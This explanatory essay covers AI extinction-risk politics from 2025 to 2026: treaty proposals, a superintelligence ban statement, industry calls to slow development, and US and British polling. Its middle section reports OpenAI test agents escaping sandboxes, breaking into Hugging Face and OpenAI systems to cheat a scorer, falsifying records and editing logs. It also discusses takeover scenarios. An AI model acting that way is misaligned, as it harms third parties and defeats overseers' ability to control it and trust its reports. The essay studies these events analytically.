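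The restrictions would apply to individual scientists. A note to *Article IX* suggests that countries might expand the definition of crimes against humanity to include a researcher's deliberate attempt to build a superintelligence. Scher acknowledged that dangerous AI work would be hard to tell from harmless work. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, but the same chips can train both dangerous and harmless models.

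The book became a New York Times bestseller and brought Yudkowsky's ideas to a wider public than his 2008 academic chapter had. Reviewers disagreed about whether it made its case well. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and said all that mattered was whether the book's central claim was correct.

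*More Was Possible*, Collier's review for a magazine whose readers know the subject well, was the most hostile of these. Collier found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that they never fully explained. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objected to their certainty. Alexander, the co-author of *AI 2027*, made the same objection more gently in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He recalled asking the institute why he should recommend it for a grant when other groups had more impressive staff. The institute's answer was "moral clarity", whereas most people in AI safety, including Alexander, were uncertain and confused.

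People can support strong action without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could still support a treaty, and one blogger who thought the odds of anyone dying were low still wanted serious international cooperation. But the lower the chance of extinction, the more the treaty's drawbacks matter, including delays to medical and scientific advances.

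### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) for people to sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people will develop it safely and controllably.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers. It would be very hard to meet, because the 2023 letters had shown how deeply leading researchers disagreed, and the statement does not specify who would decide that they had reached a consensus. The second condition departed further from earlier letters. It would keep the ban in place until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that one would be safe. The institute published a poll alongside the statement to argue that Americans did not want one.

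More than 700 people had signed when the campaign began, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The "giants" in the headline were scientists such as Hinton, not large AI companies. By that evening, the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, nearly twice the number on the pause letter after six weeks. Anyone could sign, so the total measures the campaign's reach but is a poor guide to what share of the public agreed.

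The signatories were unusually varied. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, joined Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, who had all signed earlier warnings. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actor Stephen Fry and five Nobel laureates. Particle News' *700 leaders urge immediate halt to building superintelligent AI* names Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed, and the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named him before Hinton.

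### Why a ban, and why so many signed

The institute's demands had grown from research in 2015 to a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. One reason was that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call for a pause, as noted in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Another was that companies had become open about their aims. Few people were seriously trying to build superintelligence in 2015, but by 2025 several leading companies had said it was their goal, and the statement's introduction gives this as the reason for concern. A six-month pause also makes little sense to anyone who thinks the problem is unsolved and does not know how long a solution will take.

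The 2015 letter had united optimists and pessimists by asking for very little. The 2025 statement made a stronger demand, which would normally attract fewer people, but it united them by offering many reasons for that demand. Its introduction lists the loss of livelihoods, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, as well as risks to national security and possible extinction. A priest could sign for the sake of human dignity and a trade unionist to protect jobs, without either accepting the technical argument. The condition about public consent gave a further reason to people who mainly objected to a few companies deciding for everyone. Tegmark and his colleagues also warned that advanced systems could help bioterrorists, which is a danger of misuse. The signatures are therefore good evidence of broad opposition to building superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that the signatories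 feared it would escape human control.

Most signatories also had less to give up than the demand suggests. Nobody was using a superintelligence, so a person could sign the statement and go on using a chatbot. The introduction is also favorable toward AI tools that could bring health and prosperity.

Useful tools are hard to separate from superintelligence in practice. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by improving a coding assistant, and no single step looks like the start of a forbidden project. A government that banned only the finished machine might act too late, but acting early enough would mean restricting ordinary AI research as well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such restrictions, so their treaty covers training runs and the work of individual researchers. The statement does not specify which research a government should stop, so Bannon and Rice could both sign it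 without agreeing on that question.

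## The 2026 agent incident and the call for a slowdown

In October 2025 most people calling for a ban on superintelligence worked outside the companies trying to build it. Eleven months later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all said AI development should slow down. In between, AI models became much better at hacking, and a group of them broke out of a test and attacked another company.

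In April 2026 Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws.

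On 4 June Anthropic argued in a blog post that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. According to Semafor, the company said its model Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code and had begun to propose research directions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that some critics doubted self-improvement was close. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued instead that democratic governments must set the rules and that no "one lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

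Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted governments to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions were too slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He proposed compulsory testing of the most advanced models, as for cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted governments to block or reverse the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That same week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public with extra safeguards.

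### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

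OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, including a research model it never meant to release. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are computers cut off from the outside world, and used weaker safeguards than in its public products to see what the models could do. The agents found ways to message each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026).

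The agents did all this to pass a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. When a task seemed impossible, many agents tried riskier and riskier ways round it instead of giving up.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as the company's report. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they took only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. However, the agents believed that the automated scorer would check how they had found each answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were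 looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, according to the technology newsletter Platformer (*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*). The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early for the good of the group. Others falsified records of what they had done or tried to edit the logs, though they mostly failed. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered warning a human, but none in which an agent did. Because the transcripts ran to thousands of pages, the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

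People at OpenAI had seen signs of this earlier but had not understood them. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July a security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused and rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. The managers in charge did not realise that the agents had been cooperating, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings. In late September the New York Times reported that executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

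### What the attack was evidence of

The evidence for this attack is far better than for the three alarms of 2017 to 2023. OpenAI and the outside investigators both published long reports, with extracts from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The agents also resemble Hamilton's imaginary drone, which cut off its operator to protect its score, but they were real and did damage outside the simulation.

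The agents' behaviour supports instrumental convergence in particular. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group later. Some ended their own runs, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument. He claimed only that an agent has reason to preserve itself when that serves its goal, and here stopping served the goal better.

The reports also support the claim that developers find it hard to give a model the goals they intend. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during the training of its research model, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on in order to get a solution. It could work out what people wanted but did something else. Concern about this problem has largely replaced the older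 worry about badly worded orders.

The attack is much weaker evidence that a takeover is approaching. None of the agents was close to superintelligent, and they often got in each other's way. One complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) described agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. That is fair in the ordinary sense, but under the strict definition, control is lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the research model.

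OpenAI set impossible tasks, weakened the safeguards and overlooked the warnings. An optimist could call these ordinary mistakes, and the company has promised to fix them all, which is how LeCun expected engineers to deal with unsafe machines. But this approach also requires engineers to notice the fault in time, and the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

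Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was estimating how far the agents' behaviour had already gone, not the probability of a takeover. She worried that more capable agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw later models into it, and she thought agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence did not rule out that something similar had already happened at OpenAI, since the investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own research computers. He doubted that it had, because people would have noticed the consequences by then.

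In 2021 Carlsmith predicted that "warning shots" would probably come before any catastrophe, and OpenAI used the same phrase for the attack. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, from American state legislators and dated 3 September 2026, used it too.

### A petition, a resignation and an essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first admission, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, the blogger Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324, and it eventually approached 1,400.

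The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Few people that senior had signed the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped some of their work at once. The new petition asked for much less. Fortune (2026) described its aim as building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", so people could sign it without believing that a slowdown was already necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed how much support such a request could get inside the companies.

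The employees appealed to the government because no company wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose a company has one rival. If the rival races ahead, the company loses customers by slowing down and does little to reduce the danger. If the rival slows down, the company can win customers by racing. Each company therefore does better commercially by racing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced.

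In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the debate about AI safety "broke into the public consciousness" that week, mainly because of Coxon's resignation. This was a reporter's impression, and polls are a better guide to public opinion. Still, the attack on Hugging Face had already been in the news for seven weeks. Like Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, a resignation over the danger of AI made a simpler story than a technical report.

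Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that every leading company, including his own, Anthropic, should act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

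He did not want to stop AI development altogether. He expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father had died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. Amodei's plan had three parts:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of its own employees.
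2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, stressed that the access would be permanent. Permanent access matters because the attack on Hugging Face grew out of training and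 testing, when the public could not yet use the research model.

Outside evaluators would also ease the companies' dilemma, because a company is more likely to keep to a limit if it can check whether its rivals do too. But evaluators can only report a breach. Someone still has to set the limit and punish companies that exceed it, so the first part of the plan would do little to slow anyone down without the second.

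For the third part, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each country with enough to deter the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much less clear what they would count to measure the speed of self-improvement.

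Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers in 2026 could learn a great deal from existing models, he argued, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This answers Ng's old complaint that nobody could do useful work on such a distant problem. Amodei's criticism of the pause letter is less convincing, because the letter also called for regulators, audits and legal liability. He now wanted similar institutions, and they might have existed by 2026 if governments had started on them in 2023.

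Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has real costs. Days earlier, OpenAI had published its own call for compulsory national safety requirements, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI had also offered to support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

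### Six to twelve months

In the most widely quoted part of his essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the attack "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He wrote that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

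The forecast is more cautious than many retellings of it. Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do, and he assumed that its goals would be as badly flawed as those of the July agents. Berkowitz's article quoted the passage in full, but its opening reduced the forecast to a warning that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months", omitting the later end of the range. The forecast period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody could yet say in early December 2026 whether Amodei was right.

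He gave no calculation, but METR's measurements allow a rough check on how far abilities might grow. METR reported on 20 November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year. The July agents had already broken into two companies' systems, so it is plausible that such a group could become much more capable.

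Predicting a takeover of "the entire internet" is a much bigger claim, because a botnet would have to defeat many different kinds of computers and networks while their owners repaired them, possibly with help from AI. A model that can work for ten times as long does not necessarily get past ten times as many defences. Amodei did not specify how much of the internet a botnet would have to control, or for how long, so people could still disagree after the deadline about whether the forecast had come true.

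The other assumption, that agents would stay as misaligned as they were in July, may also be wrong. Mythos 5.2's better test results in November are a hopeful sign, though they are harder to trust because the model suspected it was being tested. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company had a robust solution. The UK AI Security Institute had found that every model in one of its studies of hacking tried to cheat at least sometimes.

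Cotra's estimate of six months for a hidden operation inside an AI company is not independent support for Amodei's, because he had read her team's report and cited it. Even if the forecast came true in full, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would fall short of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, and Carlsmith thought people would probably recover even from a disaster of that size. A reader can take the forecast seriously as a warning about hacking without accepting that it leads to extinction.

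### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown mainly because he did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. This objection is serious because if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the same dangerous systems might still arrive a little later, built by developers American voters could not influence. Amodei replied that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and his company wanted the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. But he also hoped to gain an extra year or two. If Chinese companies were less than a year behind, the United States would lose its lead during a delay that long, unless China slowed down too or the chip controls worked very well.

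Mark Zuckerberg also rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' petition, but he did not necessarily disagree with Zuckerberg, because the petition asked only for the ability to slow down. Companies that had avoided an incident like OpenAI's could also reasonably ask why its mistakes should slow them down. Amodei answered that other companies, including his own, had come close enough to a similar incident to learn from OpenAI's.

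Some investors suspected that the leading AI companies wanted rules that would hold back their competitors. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei's plan does carry this risk, since a large company can afford tests and evaluators more easily than a small one. But Palihapitiya's objection is about who would benefit, and a rule that benefits Anthropic could still make AI safer. Musk's support also involved a business interest, because Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him.

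On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Competition law exists partly to stop rival firms from agreeing to hold back their products, and the companies' customers were paying for better models. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought they could begin without one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators.

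Money was another obstacle to a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a leaked prospectus, it set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors had so far rewarded AI companies mainly for speed. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested judging the companies as people judge airlines, by whether flights arrive safely and on time.

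### What governments did

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign an agreement he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The single-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

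The White House agreement adopted the first part of Amodei's plan, the outside evaluators, but did not require anyone to slow down, so both Amodei and Zuckerberg's company could sign it. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The agreement's official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day, Trump had ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to make the new term law. Under the order, a program that sorts a government department's mail would be called Super Intelligence. If the usage spread, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would read like a call to prohibit all AI, and people who feared a machine smarter than humanity would need a new word for it.

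The third part of Amodei's plan also made a little progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an attack that crossed borders, but it would not limit what either country builds.

In the sequel, Amodei turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing in general. But he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Wanting that option is compatible with thinking a pause undesirable, but the option has little value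 if a pause is infeasible.

Some critics thought Anthropic was part of the problem. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023, published another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, it criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the total measures distrust of Anthropic rather than fear of superintelligence.

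On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. This stated the worry more directly than anything in the declaration that 28 countries had signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. His office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. British companies were not yet under any general legal duty to keep humans in control of AI. A parliamentary committee had asked for a law on AI in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

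### Whether development has slowed

OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the July attack, and in August it said it would slow work on a new model, Astra, because of worries about hacking. The delays were short. In September Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and by the end of November OpenAI had released a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same month.

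The available measurements do not show a slowdown either. On 20 November, METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Its assessment of Anthropic suggests the same, but it covers only the first weeks after Amodei's essay, and a policy change would take longer than that to affect finished models.

Under Altman's definition of pacing, progress only has to be slower than it otherwise could be, so a company can speed up and still claim to be holding back. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished models whether that claim is true. Evaluators inside the company could look for postponed training runs or models it had decided not to release. But the public would also need to see what they found, and it might not, given that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

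## What polls show about public belief

No pollster has asked the public the same question about superintelligence from 2015 through 2026. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI record a single moment and that long comparable series are rare. There are three shorter series on whether AI might end humanity, two American and one British. Each tracks change reasonably well over the years it covers, but the questions differ, so joining the series would create rises and falls that never happened.

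### Questions that pollsters have repeated

The earliest series starts in April 2015, when Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines might one day put the existence of the human race at risk. In that poll, 44 per cent were worried and 55 per cent were not. When Monmouth University (2023) asked again in January 2023, 55 per cent were worried. The second poll was a telephone survey of 805 adults, according to a list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts.

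An 11-point rise is too large to be due to chance in polls of this kind, but it could have happened at any time in those eight years. By January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for two months, and 60 per cent of Monmouth's respondents had heard of it or something similar. None of that year's open letters had appeared yet.

Monmouth also repeated a more general question that the firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987, on whether AI would do more harm or more good. The share expecting more harm barely changed, from 39 per cent in 1987 to 41 per cent in 2023, while the share expecting more good fell from 20 to 9 per cent.

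In its American series, which has more readings, YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". It put the question to a very large sample in April 2023, days after the letter calling for a pause (YouGov, 2023), and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). Later results are available for late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

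| Date | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov also recorded 37 per cent in March 2025. The margin of error in the 2026 poll was 3.8 points. Because both polls in a comparison are subject to error, the margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2). The fall of 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is therefore almost certainly real. The rise of 6 points between March and June 2025 barely exceeds the margin, and the further rise of 2 points could easily be chance. Americans were about as concerned in the spring of 2026 as they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable.

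The question was the last of three in the April 2023 survey but came thirtieth in 2026, after questions about deepfakes, lost jobs and the use of deadly force, so the rounds are not perfectly comparable. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys and weights their answers to resemble the population, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the stated margin of error.

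YouGov (2023) has tracked which threats Britons think are most likely to cause human extinction, letting them choose up to three. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 per cent in 2016 and 7 per cent in a February 2022 survey of 1,747 adults (YouGov, 2022). It reached 17 per cent in June 2023, just after the statement on extinction. Support for government contingency plans against a threat from robots or AI rose earlier, from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2022, which YouGov described as the biggest change for any threat in that period. By 2023 it was 64 per cent. But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

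### How the wording changes the answer

Monmouth's January 2023 poll found that a majority of Americans were worried, while YouGov's April 2023 poll found that a minority were concerned. A reader comparing them might conclude that fear fell nine points in less than three months, just as GPT-4 and the pause letter came out.

Most of the gap comes from people without an opinion. In YouGov's online survey 13 per cent chose "not sure", but hardly anyone in Monmouth's telephone survey failed to answer. An online form shows "not sure" as one more button, whereas a telephone interviewer usually records it only if the person volunteers it. Leaving these people out of both polls gives:

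- Monmouth: 55 / (55 + 44) = 56 per cent
- YouGov: 46 / (46 + 40) = 53 per cent

A difference that small could be due to chance. The calculation assumes that undecided respondents would have split like everyone else, which may be wrong, but it shows that the two polls are compatible.

Wording can make a much bigger difference. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which 75 per cent of Democratic voters and 78 per cent of Republican voters believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three months later, only 43 per cent of adults told YouGov they were concerned that it would end the human race. People can believe that AI could threaten humanity without being concerned that it will, just as most would agree that an asteroid could destroy humanity but few worry about it.

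Some answers are harder to reconcile. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. Within weeks, 45 per cent were concerned that AI would do so. The broader question should have produced the higher figure, because it covers AI as well as other technologies such as nuclear weapons. The difference is small enough to be chance, but many respondents were probably reacting to whatever the question brought to mind, and "AI" brings HAL and Skynet to mind more readily than "a technology" does.

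Results differ again when polls ask for a probability. In earlier work described by Rethink Priorities (2024), Americans estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent. Carlsmith had used his six steps to estimate a probability of about 5 per cent for a somewhat broader kind of catastrophe by 2070. The median respondent was thus more pessimistic than a specialist known for taking the danger seriously. This is weak evidence of a considered belief, because people are bad at putting numbers on remote events, and someone who has no idea may choose a figure well above 1 per cent.

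### The polls of autumn 2026

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico over three days beginning on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the total at "about two-thirds". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added the figures correctly but misreported them as a measure of fear. Respondents were rating a risk, and a person who calls a risk moderate may not be afraid of it. Thirty-seven per cent rated the risk higher than moderate.

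Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The largest figure of the season came on 30 September, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73 per cent of adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 45 per cent in April, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of", and 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents were unsure, against about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's. Concern may also have risen after the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, but the two polls can't show by how much.

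Unlike most pollsters, Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose agents. The 73 per cent therefore includes many people whose main fear is misuse. They may also worry about agents, so more than 33 per cent may fear losing control of AI, but 33 per cent is a better guide than 73 per cent to how many Americans put that fear first.

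A late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked more directly about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The second result concerns loss of control and not just harm, but it applies only if someone builds the machine, and many Americans doubt that anyone will. In YouGov's April survey, 54 per cent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, 27 per cent thought it unlikely and 19 per cent were unsure.

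*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. It would be odd to oppose human control when an interviewer suggests it, so the figure for human control is weak evidence of how dangerous people think AI is. In May, 71 per cent had told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lower figure in October does not necessarily mean that opinion softened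 over the summer, because the two polls were run by different pollsters using different surveys.

### Stop, pause or slow down

Estimates of how many Americans want to halt AI development range from under a third to almost two thirds. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its own survey with the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

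The Politico and Quinnipiac polls differ mainly in the number of options they offered. Politico's respondents chose between pausing and continuing, whereas Quinnipiac's had four choices, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30 per cent would choose a pause over continuing, another 18 points, or about two in five of those who preferred a slowdown, would have to do the same to reach Politico's 48 per cent. That is quite plausible, so both polls could be accurate. Many people want AI companies to do less than they are doing, and how far they seem willing to go depends on which options they see.

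The institute paid for the survey while campaigning for the ban, so there is good reason to check its results against other polls. A pause "until safety is proven" is also easy to support, because opposing it sounds like supporting unsafe machines. But the survey's other main result, that nearly three quarters of adults wanted slow and heavily regulated development, is well supported. In Quinnipiac's poll, which had no connection with the campaign, 77 per cent wanted to slow or stop development, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

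### Ranked against other fears

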